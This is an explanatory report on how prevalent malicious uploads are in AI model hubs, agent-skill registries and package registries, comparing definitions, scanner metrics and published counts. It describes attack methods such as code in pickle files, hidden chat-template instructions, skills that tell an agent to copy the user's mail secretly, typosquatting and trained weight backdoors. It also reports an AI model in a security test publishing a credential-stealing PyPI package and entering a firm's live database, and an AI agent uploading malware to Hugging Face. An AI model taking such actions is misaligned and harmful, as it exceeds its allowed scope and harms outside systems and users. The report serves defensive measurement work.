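# Measuring how common malicious uploads are in open AI model and plugin repositories

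## What are these repositories, and what does a prevalence figure measure?

Open repositories are websites where people publish software, AI models and add-ons for others to download. The largest one for AI models is Hugging Face, and since late 2025 a group of newer sites has appeared for sharing *agent skills*, small add-ons that teach an AI agent a task. Almost anyone can upload to these sites, and some uploaders publish malware, such as programs that steal passwords or give an outsider control of the user's computer. Security firms and academics have tried to measure how common these uploads are. Their estimates range from one or two in a million to almost one in two, and much of that gap comes from how they counted.

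In this report, an *artifact* is anything that someone uploads for others to install or load: a model, a dataset, a software package, a browser extension or a skill. A *registry* is a site that hosts or lists artifacts, and a *model hub* is a registry for AI models. On these sites, "repository" usually means one project's folder, with its files and their history, which is narrower than the everyday sense. A model on Hugging Face, for example, occupies one repository.

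### Who uploads, and what happens on installation

The oldest registries of this kind serve programmers. npm distributes JavaScript packages and PyPI distributes Python packages. A developer types one command to fetch a package and the other packages it depends on. The code then runs with the developer's permissions, sometimes during installation. Anyone with an account can publish. Browser extension stores work similarly, but the code runs inside the browser, where it may be able to read the pages the user visits.

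Model hubs brought the same arrangement to AI. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) listed the 15 most popular hubs in July 2024. Hugging Face had 752,269 models and the runner-up, Spark NLP, had 41,346. Hugging Face has more than quadrupled since then, and most of its models are recent. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) counted 100,576 new model repositories in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. Thousands of models arrive every day, too many to review by hand, so Hugging Face runs automatic scans and shows the results on each file's page. Since October 2025 those results have included verdicts from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware.

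An agent skill is a folder containing written instructions in a file named SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent reads the file, decides when the skill applies, and then follows the instructions or runs the scripts. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 9 March 2026 the registry Skills.sh listed 86,800 skills, SkillsDirectory 36,109, and ClawHub, which mainly serves users of the agent OpenClaw, 18,412. The registries have very different rules for admitting skills. ClawHub hosts the skills itself, reviews them, and requires publishers to log in through the code-sharing site GitHub. Skills.sh has no login for publishers and adds a skill to its index when somebody downloads that skill from GitHub with the site's own tool.

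A page of plain English in a skill can do harm because an agent reads it and can act on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that an installed skill typically gets all the permissions of the person who installed it, with little or no further confirmation. A malicious script in the skill's folder can use those permissions, and so can a sentence that tells the agent to collect the user's passwords.

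### How a model repository can run or trigger code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called *weights*, which do nothing on their own. To cause harm, an upload must include code or instructions somewhere in the repository, and three places where these can appear matter for counting.

Pickle is a Python format for saving objects to disk, and for years it was the usual way to save weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* guide describes a pickle as a stack of instructions that Python runs in order to rebuild the saved object. Those instructions can import and call any function available on the computer, so opening the file can run a program. Hugging Face reads each uploaded pickle without running it, lists the functions it would import, and highlights suspicious ones, but warns that this check is not foolproof. A newer format, safetensors,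 holds only numbers, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* page explains that its standard library loads safetensors files whenever a repository has them. Code in model weights does not prove bad intent, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, which introduces a scanner from the security firm JFrog, points out.

Some model repositories include custom Python code. The loading library can build a standard design from a configuration file alone, but a new design may have parts that no configuration file can describe. Its makers therefore ship Python files with the weights, and the library runs those files when it loads the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code across five hubs. In Hugging Face's library, the user has to permit the code with a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is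 off by default. However, Rapid7, a security company, describes a flaw in Diffusers, a popular library for image-generating models, that let a repository's code run even with the setting off. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaw.

A chat template is the small program that turns a conversation into the single long text that a language model reads. In GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, the template sits inside the model file; other formats keep it in a separate file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that the common programs for running GGUF files prevent the template from reaching the operating system, but it can still add instructions that the user never sees. The model may then urge the user to run a command, or an agent with access to the command line may run one itself. In 2024, Zhao and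 colleagues had rated GGUF as safe from code injection, "as of current knowledge". That rating was fair for the attack they had in mind, but a count that relied on it would have skipped the files that Düzgün found.

A repository can also carry malware in an ordinary script that people have to run themselves. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a copycat of an OpenAI release on Hugging Face's trending list, with over 200,000 downloads. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded password-stealing software. A scanner that opens only model files would miss this script.

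### Prevalence as a fraction

A prevalence figure is the number of malicious artifacts divided by the number of artifacts examined. Anyone who computes one has to decide, explicitly or not, what counts as malicious, which unit to count, which population to draw from, and when to examine it.

Differing definitions of "malicious" are probably the biggest obstacle to comparing prevalence figures. An artifact is *flagged* if at least one automated scanner marks it as suspicious, unsafe or malicious. It is *confirmed malicious* if someone has reviewed its code or behaviour and judged it intentionally harmful under a stated definition. *4M Models Scanned*, an update from Protect AI, whose scanner checks Hugging Face, treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, regardless of intent. To count an artifact as malicious, Liu and colleagues require one of six harmful behaviours, such as credential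 theft, and signs that its author intended it.

Prevalence figures can also be misread when their units differ. Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 issues across 51,700 models, so a careless reader can pair the wrong numerator and denominator. Copies also affect the count. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the security firm Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counting a skill again each time someone had republished it under a new name or account.

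A prevalence figure depends on which repositories are counted. Düzgün found five malicious repositories among all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.5 per million. All five held GGUF files, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number of repositories with such files as 226,310, which makes the rate among them 22 per million. The figure depends as much on when the scan is done. This scan took place on 26 November 2026, and Faisal reported two days later that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, so a repeat scan on 29 November would not have found any of them.

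### An example with 10,000 uploads

Suppose a registry opens on 1 January and receives 10,000 uploads during the year, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner checks each one on arrival, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of malicious artifacts that the scanner flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless artifacts that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. *Specificity* is one minus this rate, here 95%. *Precision* is the share of flagged artifacts that are malicious, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. About six of every seven flagged artifacts are therefore harmless, even though the scanner catches 80% of malicious uploads and flags only 5% of harmless ones.

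*Incidence* is the number or share of new uploads in a period that are malicious, including those later removed. For this registry it is 100 in 10,000, or 1% for the year. *Point prevalence* is the share of artifacts available at a given moment that are malicious. If the registry takes down 70 of the malicious uploads by 31 December and removes nothing else, 9,930 artifacts remain, 30 of them malicious, so the point prevalence that day is 0.3%.

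An analyst could therefore correctly calculate and publish any of four figures for the same registry in the same year: 5.75% (everything flagged), 1% (incidence), 0.8% (the 80 that reviewers confirm after checking everything flagged) or 0.3% (point prevalence).

If only 20 of the 10,000 uploads were malicious, the same scanner would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones. The malicious share would be a fifth of what it was, but the flagged share would fall only from 5.75% to 5.15%, and precision would drop to about 3%. When malicious uploads are this rare, the flagged share depends almost entirely on the scanner's false alarms.

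### Four published figures

The real figures are spread far more widely than the invented ones.

| Registry and date | Published figure | Per million | What the numerator holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub, March 2026 (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 46.8% of skills | 468,000 | Skills that the registry's own scans flagged |
| Hugging Face, April 2025 (Protect AI) | 3.7% of repositories | 37,000 | Models with at least one "unsafe/suspicious" issue |
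| Two skill registries, January 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.16% of skills | 1,600 | Skills confirmed malicious after test runs and manual review |
| Hugging Face, November 2026 (Düzgün) | 5 of 3.27 million repositories | 1.5 | Malicious GGUF models still online |

The highest figure is about 300,000 times the lowest. Some of that gap must reflect real differences, since skills and models are different things and the sites screen them differently. But the definition alone changes the figure a lot, even for the same skills in the same month. Liu and colleagues began with 98,380 skills, and an automatic first pass marked 4,287 (4.4%) as candidates. Test runs and manual review left 157 (0.16%). Scanners also disagree, with Holzbauer and colleagues reporting flagged shares of 23% on Skills.sh, 6% on SkillsDirectory and 46.8% on ClawHub. They treat all three as alerts that need interpretation.

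The low figures, by contrast, are better read as minimums than as estimates of the true rate. Liu and colleagues ran and reviewed only the skills that their first pass had picked out, so their count excludes any malicious skills it missed. Düzgün's count of five covers only the malicious GGUF models still online on the day, so it excludes any that Hugging Face had already taken down.

Registry operators need prevalence figures to decide how much to spend on screening and whether to block flagged uploads or only label them. Companies need them to decide whether staff may download models directly. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran an internal copy of Hugging Face, where Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Regulators considering a duty to screen uploads need to know how large the problem is, and researchers need a realistic rate to judge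 whether a detector would be usable in practice.

Many of the figures come from firms that sell scanners. Protect AI sells the scanner behind the 3.7%, and Snyk used its own tool to find its 76 skills. Academic teams can have a stake in their counts too, since they often publish them to show what a new detector can do. For example, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces the detector ModelShield along with the 41 malicious models it found in 145,000 recent uploads. A commercial interest does not make a number false, and Protect AI says openly that it flags anything that can run code. That policy makes sense for a firm that protects customers, because a missed attack usually harms a customer more than a false alarm does. But the resulting 3.7% measures how many models could run code in a risky way, and it is a poor guide to how many people upload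 models to harm someone.

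## What counts as malicious?

Protect AI's definition is one of the widest in use. From widest to narrowest, definitions count an artifact as malicious if it can run code, contains a vulnerability, breaks the registry's rules, behaves harmfully, or behaves harmfully as its author intended. This order is approximate. For example, even the widest definition would exclude a malicious skill that contains no code.

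### Five definitions

The ability to run code is easy to check across millions of models, and a definition based on it catches most attacks hidden in a pickle or a Python file. It also catches every model whose maker used an old format or wrote unusual loading code for good reasons. For agent skills, it barely separates malicious from harmless ones, because many skills are meant to run commands and handle private data. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills, with the registry's verdict on each, in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Their keyword search found that 79.8% of the skills mention sensitive data or operations that could move it elsewhere.

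Counting vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, groups careless authors with hostile ones. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a scan with Cisco's Skill Scanner that rated 10.7% as critical. Neither checked whether the suspicious patterns came from abuse or from ordinary functions. A carelessly written skill can do its user as much damage as a hostile one, so these figures are useful, but largely measure how well people write skills.

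A registry's own rules may ban more than malicious code. Hugging Face's content policy, as ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* recorded it in May 2026, bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access, and content that tries to transmit or generate malicious code. It also bans cryptocurrency mining, offering people rewards for likes, and filling repositories with irrelevant data. Rules also differ between sites. GitHub allows people to post exploits and malware samples for research and assumes that they mean well, but under its policy npm, which it owns, is for installing and running code, not for research. A demonstration that GitHub allows could therefore break the rules on npm.

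A definition based on harmful behaviour depends on what an artifact does to the person who installs it, not on whether it breaks a rule. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, call a skill malicious when its behaviour would harm the installing user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. They put *dual-use* skills, which are built for attack or evasion but aren't aimed at the installer, in a separate class. Their detector scanned about 135,000 skills, and two of the researchers reviewed 359 that it had flagged. They judged 131 malicious and 80 dual-use, so the count is 131 or 211, depending on whether dual-use skills are included.

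The narrowest definition also requires intent. The table below lists the six behaviours that Liu and colleagues look for, each with a similar but innocent behaviour. They count a skill as malicious only if its implementation also points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug.

| Behaviour | What it covers | Innocent relative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credential theft | Collecting keys, tokens or passwords without authorisation | A deployment tool that reads the user's key in order to log in |
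| Data exfiltration | Sending sensitive data to outside servers | A backup tool |
| Remote execution | Downloading and running code from elsewhere | An ordinary installer |
| Privilege abuse | Raising permissions beyond the stated function | A setup script that needs administrator rights |
| Agent manipulation | Inserting instructions that bypass safety controls | A skill that tells the agent to skip needless confirmations |
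| Hidden functionality | Capabilities that nobody could infer from the description | A feature that the author forgot to document |

Much ordinary software installs itself by downloading and running a script, so the remote-execution row relies mainly on the intent requirement to separate malicious uploads from harmless ones. To find evidence of intent, Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys. Reading the credentials did not count as theft unless the skill also sent them outside the container. Two reviewers then compared each skill's behavior with its description, and a skill counted as malicious only if both independently concluded that malice was at least probable.

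Of the 157 skills the reviewers confirmed as malicious, 115 had capabilities that their descriptions gave no hint of. One email skill told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address and not to mention it, which leaves little doubt about its author's intent. The definition excludes careless flaws, attacks on the language model itself, and anything whose purpose the reviewers couldn't establish.

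### Hard cases

The definitions disagree most about uploads that look hostile and may not be, or that look harmless and may not stay that way. Applied to seven such uploads, they come out roughly like this:

| Upload | Runs code | Vulnerability | Breaks policy | Harmful behaviour | Harm with intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's demonstration that opens a remote connection | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Disputed |
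| Inert file for testing scanners | No | No | No | No | No |
| Openly described attack tool | Yes | No | Varies by site | Not to the installer | No |
| Payload that stays dormant | Yes | No | Yes | Only if it fires | Yes, if someone reads the code |
| Lookalike name, harmless content | No | No | Varies by site | No | Can't tell |
| Empty repository awaiting a payload | No | No | Can't tell | No | Can't tell |
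| Useful skill with undisclosed remote control | Yes | Yes | Needs review | Possibly | No |

Researchers' demonstrations have already inflated a well-known count of malicious models. In early 2024 JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face, and Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) reported them all as malicious. According to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a reprint of an Ars Technica story, most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users. JFrog called only 10 "truly malicious" because loading them compromised the user's security.

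Even that line is hard to draw. One flagged model, goober2, tried to open a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets a remote operator type commands on the victim's machine. The connection led to a South Korean research network, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes this as a hint that security researchers made the model. A stranger who loaded goober2 would still have given control of their machine to whoever was listening. About a fifth of the flagged models, or around 20, opened reverse shells. If only 10 models were truly malicious, JFrog must have classed roughly half of these or more as not malicious.

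Files for testing scanners cause more clear-cut errors. Antivirus scanners deliberately flag the EICAR test file, a standard harmless file, so that people can check that the scanners work. Hugging Face hosts a repository of such files, which a count of flagged repositories would include. Similar errors occur in skill registries. Of the 27 false alarms that Etteib and colleagues found, some were skills containing fake credentials planted to test secret-scanning tools, and others were skills that warn users about malware.

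Etteib and colleagues also found skills with words like "stealer" or "malicious" in the title, which they suspect people uploaded for testing. They still counted these as malicious, because an innocent-looking skill could tell an agent to fetch one. Of their 131 malicious skills, 49 have obvious intent, either from the title or from blatant instructions to send data out, while in the other 82 the intent is hidden. Someone estimating how many malicious skills a user might install by mistake would use the 82.

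Registries disagree about whether dual-use tools count as malicious. One ClawHub skill, `pkiv/browse`, openly advertises ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub rated it malicious, though it does exactly what its description promises. Koc and colleagues, who include ClawHub's operators, compare the decision to Microsoft's handling of "potentially unwanted applications", which Microsoft acts on but keeps separate from malware. A registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool, but counting it with password stealers is harder to defend because the two harm different people.

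A definition that relies on watching an artifact run can miss malicious code that doesn't trigger during the test. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for 60 seconds. They later reviewed a sample of 413 candidates they had not confirmed, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. If the sample is representative, about 3,850 skills contain such triggers, and counting them all would raise the total from 157 to about 4,000, or from 0.16% to about 4% of the skills collected. That would be too many, since an unfired trigger may guard ordinary code. But excluding every dormant skill would miss malicious ones, such as the two Liu and colleagues counted that wait for a particular codeword.

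*Typosquatting* means registering a name that people will mistake for a more popular one. Hive Security, a security blog, lists it among five ways of attacking model hubs, and the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 was a lookalike that carried a harmful payload. When a lookalike contains nothing harmful, the uploader may be saving the name for later, measuring how many people mistype it, or protecting it on behalf of the real owner. The files alone don't show which. A small edit can also turn a harmless lookalike into an attack. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill that matched 98.3% of the original text, with three added lines that led the agent to upload the user's files to an outside server.

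An empty repository raises the same difficulty, because it can be harmless on the day of the count and hold malware a week later. Some skills delay the harm less obviously, by fetching a script from the author's server each time someone installs them. This was the most common technique in the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The author can serve a harmless script during review and replace it with a malicious one afterwards.

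Some skills carry real risk but aren't malicious. Another ClawHub skill, `gumadeiras/roku`, controls a Roku television device and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It also accepts commands through the messaging app Telegram and a local channel, without properly disclosing this or clearly restricting who can send them. ClawHub rated it suspicious, which Koc and colleagues attribute to poor disclosure, not malice. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it has hidden functionality but doesn't meet the intent requirement. The skill `scald/granola`, by contrast, is open about what it does, which is copying the user's meeting notes to local files using the login session of an app the user already has. ClawHub rated it clean for that reason, although SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky instructions and permissions, gave it a risk score of 100.

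### Uncensored models

An uncensored model is a language model that no longer refuses harmful requests, usually because someone has removed its safeguards. One method, abliteration, builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery determines whether it refuses. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised this kind of modification. If these counted as malicious, they would far outnumber everything else, at about 2,000 per million repositories compared with 1.5 per million in Düzgün's scan.

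The number of uncensored models depends on how they are counted. The security firm ThreatDown relied on publishers' labels and found more than 6,000, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. New uploads rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier study of models with altered safety behaviour, examined 8,608 repositories. Labels miss models whose makers don't advertise the change, so *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use these models, traced which models and datasets people had used to build others.

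Hugging Face's rules don't settle whether these models belong on the site. They ban content that tries to generate malicious code, but as Stokel-Walker points out, a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed to do that. Hugging Face has also enforced its rules unevenly. In early October 2026 it took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up other unrestricted models by the same uploader, and a GLM-5.3 derivative from another account whose makers say it produced working ransomware in their tests. The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and kept the others.

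The argument for calling these models malicious is based on what people can do with them. Anthropic, which sells closed models, found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He conceded that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but mass distribution saves them the trouble. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same story, also cites the ethicist Catherine Flick, who thinks the benefits don't justify the risk because nobody can recall a model after its release.

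Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, counters that the result is just a machine that answers questions, and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model in July 2026 while fending off an AI agent's attack, because the guardrails on American models hindered its defenders. This supports having models with looser guardrails, but it doesn't show that anyone needs models with none. Arditi, who told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn, favours research into ways of customising models without removing every safeguard.

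Uncensored models are dual-use. The person who downloads one gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on whoever they decide to attack with it. These models therefore belong in a separate total from malicious uploads. An uncensored model that also carries malware still counts as malicious, and two of the five malicious repositories in the November 2026 scan were of this kind. Faisal reports that one account advertised both as "uncensored" and hid a Windows program in each.

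### Uploads by AI agents

Definitions based on intent assume that a person uploaded the artifact, which stopped being a safe assumption in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional company and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model read that an employee of the company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI. It opened a PyPI account and published a package under that name that collected credentials from any machine that installed it.

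PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that automatically test new packages. One firm's system leaked a password, which the model used to get into that firm's live database.

It is unclear whether the model meant to harm anyone. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as what the model believed, but it later decided it had been wrong to make such strong claims on that basis. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions.

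Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it chose its plan. When given stronger evidence that the network was real, the model acknowledged it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without the stronger evidence. Only telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and reasoned in a biased way, but found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

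A registry's reviewers never see what the model believed about its surroundings. They see a package that steals credentials, and that is enough under Liu and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether the implementation shows deliberate abuse, not on the uploader's beliefs. The code was plainly built to harvest credentials. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, written for the package-security firm Socket, simply calls it malware. That seems right for a count of malicious uploads.

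JFrog found a less clear-cut case two months later. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a fake Llama model containing code to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had made it. The stolen data exposed an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the agent's own keys. Over the next five hours, the account published nine malformed repositories that tested how software loads a model's files, and then a second malicious model.

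Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two held malicious models, nine were the malformed tests, and two were meant to receive stolen data but were still empty. The number of malicious uploads is 13 if every repository that supported the attack counts, and two if a repository counts only when loading it would harm the user. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent, who was also running a phishing server. That looks criminal, but a hired penetration tester might run one too, and the files alone aren't enough to rule that out.

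### Backdoors trained into weights

Attackers can also hide malicious behavior in a model's weights. For example, they might train a model to write sound code in general but to insert a security hole whenever a prompt mentions a particular company. Such a model would meet even the narrowest definition of malicious, because its maker deliberately made it harmful to users and hid the harm, but no registry-wide count covers this kind of attack.

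The scanners behind the published counts look for functions, scripts, templates and known malware, but a backdoored model can be an ordinary safetensors file with none of these. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to run the model and happen to try a prompt that triggers it. That would be hard to do across a hub, since the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face alone hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, by Faisal's figures. A tester who found a model that writes insecure code would still have to show that someone trained it to do so, because models can also learn this from poor training data. Every published rate for model hubs therefore covers only malicious files and code, and nobody knows how much backdoored weights would add.

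### Should the definition be wide or narrow?

People who favour a wide definition argue that someone who takes over a device through an undisclosed control channel does the same damage whether the skill's author was hostile or careless, and that the user would want a warning either way. Intent is also hard to prove. Etteib and colleagues' reviewers could not settle 121 of their 359 cases, about a third, and Anthropic's researchers had doubts even with the model's full written reasoning. If uploads count as malicious only when someone can prove intent, the statistics will miss attackers who leave ambiguous evidence.

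The usual reply is that a registry can warn people without accusing anyone. ClawHub has a middle verdict, "suspicious", which tells users to review a skill before trusting it, and it can attach a risk notice even to a skill it rates clean. Koc and colleagues write that "advisories are not accusations". This works as long as whoever later counts the warnings doesn't treat them as accusations.

The first argument for a narrow definition is that calling a skill malicious can damage a developer who has done nothing wrong. Makers of security tools are especially at risk. Liu and colleagues used the word only for confirmed abuse, did not name the skills' authors, and left ambiguous dual-use cases to the registries' maintainers. The second argument is alert fatigue, since developers who see warnings on harmless software learn to ignore them. About a third of the skills that ClawHub rates clean still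 carry a SkillSpector notice. A firm like Protect AI may reasonably accept some alert fatigue when it blocks or labels uploads, but it can still use a narrower definition when it counts them.

The strongest reason for a narrow definition is that it makes estimates easier to compare, though it does not guarantee this. Wide definitions put the malicious share of skills at 26.1% or 10.7%, while Liu and colleagues' narrow definition puts it at 0.16%. But the review by Etteib and colleagues, which also uses a fairly narrow definition, counts 82, 131 or 211 malicious skills depending on how it treats openly hostile and dual-use skills. The 121 disputed cases widen the range further, since 36% of the flagged skills would be malicious if all of those cases were harmless and 70% if all were malicious.

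A narrow definition of "malicious" is better for measuring prevalence, as long as the study also reports what it excluded. Etteib and colleagues give separate totals for hidden attacks, open attacks, dual-use tools, false alarms and disputed cases, so readers who prefer a different definition can recalculate the figure.

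## What did earlier counts of npm, PyPI and browser extensions find?

Researchers had been counting malicious packages and browser extensions for about a decade before agent skills existed. Most of their results predate 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to what someone would find on npm, PyPI or the Chrome Web Store today. The methods are less dated, and people who study model hubs and skill registries now use much the same ones and can make the same mistakes.

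### Known malware and registry-wide scans

The easiest way to study malicious packages is to collect the ones others have reported. Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020), in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, searched security advisories and research blogs for malicious packages on several registries, including npm, PyPI, RubyGems (for Ruby) and Maven Central (for Java). They counted 469. They excluded another 59 that researchers had published as proofs of concept, because they defined malice by intent.

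An advisory names a malicious package but doesn't include its code, and the registry has usually deleted the package by the time the advisory appears. Ohm and colleagues searched old mirrors (servers that duplicate a registry), internet archives and research collections for copies, and found 174 of the 469 packages. They recovered 90% of the RubyGems packages, 64% of the PyPI ones, 29% of the npm ones and none of the ten from Maven Central. As a result, npm supplied 80% of the known malicious packages but only 63% of the recovered ones. The paper's findings about behaviour cover only the 174 recovered packages, of which 61% imitated another package's name and 56% attacked during installation.

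A collection like this has no denominator, so measuring prevalence requires searching a whole registry. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) copied PyPI, npm and RubyGems, about 1.3 million packages. They compared names, authors and release dates with those of popular packages and known malware, and searched the code for functions that reach the network, access files, start programs or run newly fetched code. They also installed and ran the packages in isolated containers, watching for signs such as an attempt to read private keys. They then checked the suspicious packages by hand and adjusted the rules whenever one turned out to be harmless.

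The scan found 339 unreported malicious packages, in addition to the 312 already reported. The table shows how including the new ones changed the rate on each registry.

| Registry | Packages | Known before the scan | Found by the scan | Per million, before | Per million, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI | 186,785 | 67 | 7 | 359 | 396 |
| npm | 997,561 | 230 | 41 | 231 | 272 |
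| RubyGems | 151,783 | 15 | 291 | 99 | 2,016 |

Before the scan, RubyGems looked like the cleanest of the three registries. Afterwards it looked the worst, by a factor of five. The packages were the same, and the only difference was that somebody had searched them. (These rates are cumulative, because the earlier reports include packages that the registries had already removed.)

Even 2,016 per million may be too low, because Duan and colleagues based their rules on earlier attacks, and such rules work best on similar attacks. They also ran packages only on Linux and admit that attackers could easily evade their checks.

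However, the count includes packages that Ohm and colleagues would have left out. Proofs of concept were the third most common type among the 651 packages. Of the packages that stole information, about three quarters took only less sensitive details such as usernames and IP addresses. The registries removed 278 of the 339 newly found packages, but npm removed only 19 of its 41. One that stayed up, `rsa-compat`, sent details of the user's operating system and software version to its developer. npm's maintainers were still investigating because npm had no policy distinguishing user tracking from stealing.

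### How long malicious packages lasted

Ohm and colleagues found that a malicious package was available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported it. The median was 67 days, but a few packages lasted much longer, up to 1,216 days, and raised the average. Duan and colleagues found that a fifth of the malicious packages they studied had stayed up for more than 400 days. In August 2019, none of the three registries claimed to scan or review uploads, and all relied on the community to report malware. Both studies' figures exclude malware that nobody had found.

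PyPI can now remove packages far faster. In 2026, it took under an hour to remove the package that Anthropic's model had uploaded. A researcher who scanned PyPI once a month would almost certainly miss a package removed that quickly.

Packages removed from a registry can remain on its mirrors. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, assembled 2,035 malicious PyPI packages and looked for them on 14 mirrors. Tsinghua University's mirror in Beijing held 1,661 of them, or 82% (the paper's introduction gives 89%). Tencent's mirror held 67%, Kakao's in South Korea held 11%, and Alibaba's held five packages. Mirrors copy new packages from PyPI at intervals, but some mirroring software may not delete packages that PyPI has removed.

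The 82% is probably too high for PyPI malware in general. When PyPI had already deleted a package, Guo and colleagues took its code from one of four mirrors, including Tsinghua's and Tencent's, so a package that no mirror had kept was less likely to be among the 2,035.

The study also used download records for 861 packages. For 622 of them, or about 72%, more time passed between discovery and the last download than between release and discovery. This is decent evidence that people could still get these packages after their exposure, but weaker evidence that anyone was harmed, because one researcher downloading a copy two years later is enough to lengthen the period after discovery.

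### What PyPI's volunteers could cope with

In 2020, PyPI began automatically scanning uploads by checking `setup.py`, the script that can run when someone installs a Python package. Its administrators switched the checks off two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) investigated why in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, later published as *Bad Snakes*. They interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic who studied malware in packages.

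Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases and its administrators took down about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute each. These are rough figures from a handful of people, but the number of takedowns matches the number of reports an administrator had time to handle. PyPI's takedown count in those years may therefore have depended as much on the volunteers' spare time as on the amount of malware.

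The interviewees considered a false-positive rate of even 0.01% too high. At 20,000 releases a week, that rate would produce two false alarms a week, each of which a volunteer has to review. Vu and colleagues concluded that an ideal scanner would stay at or below 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks.

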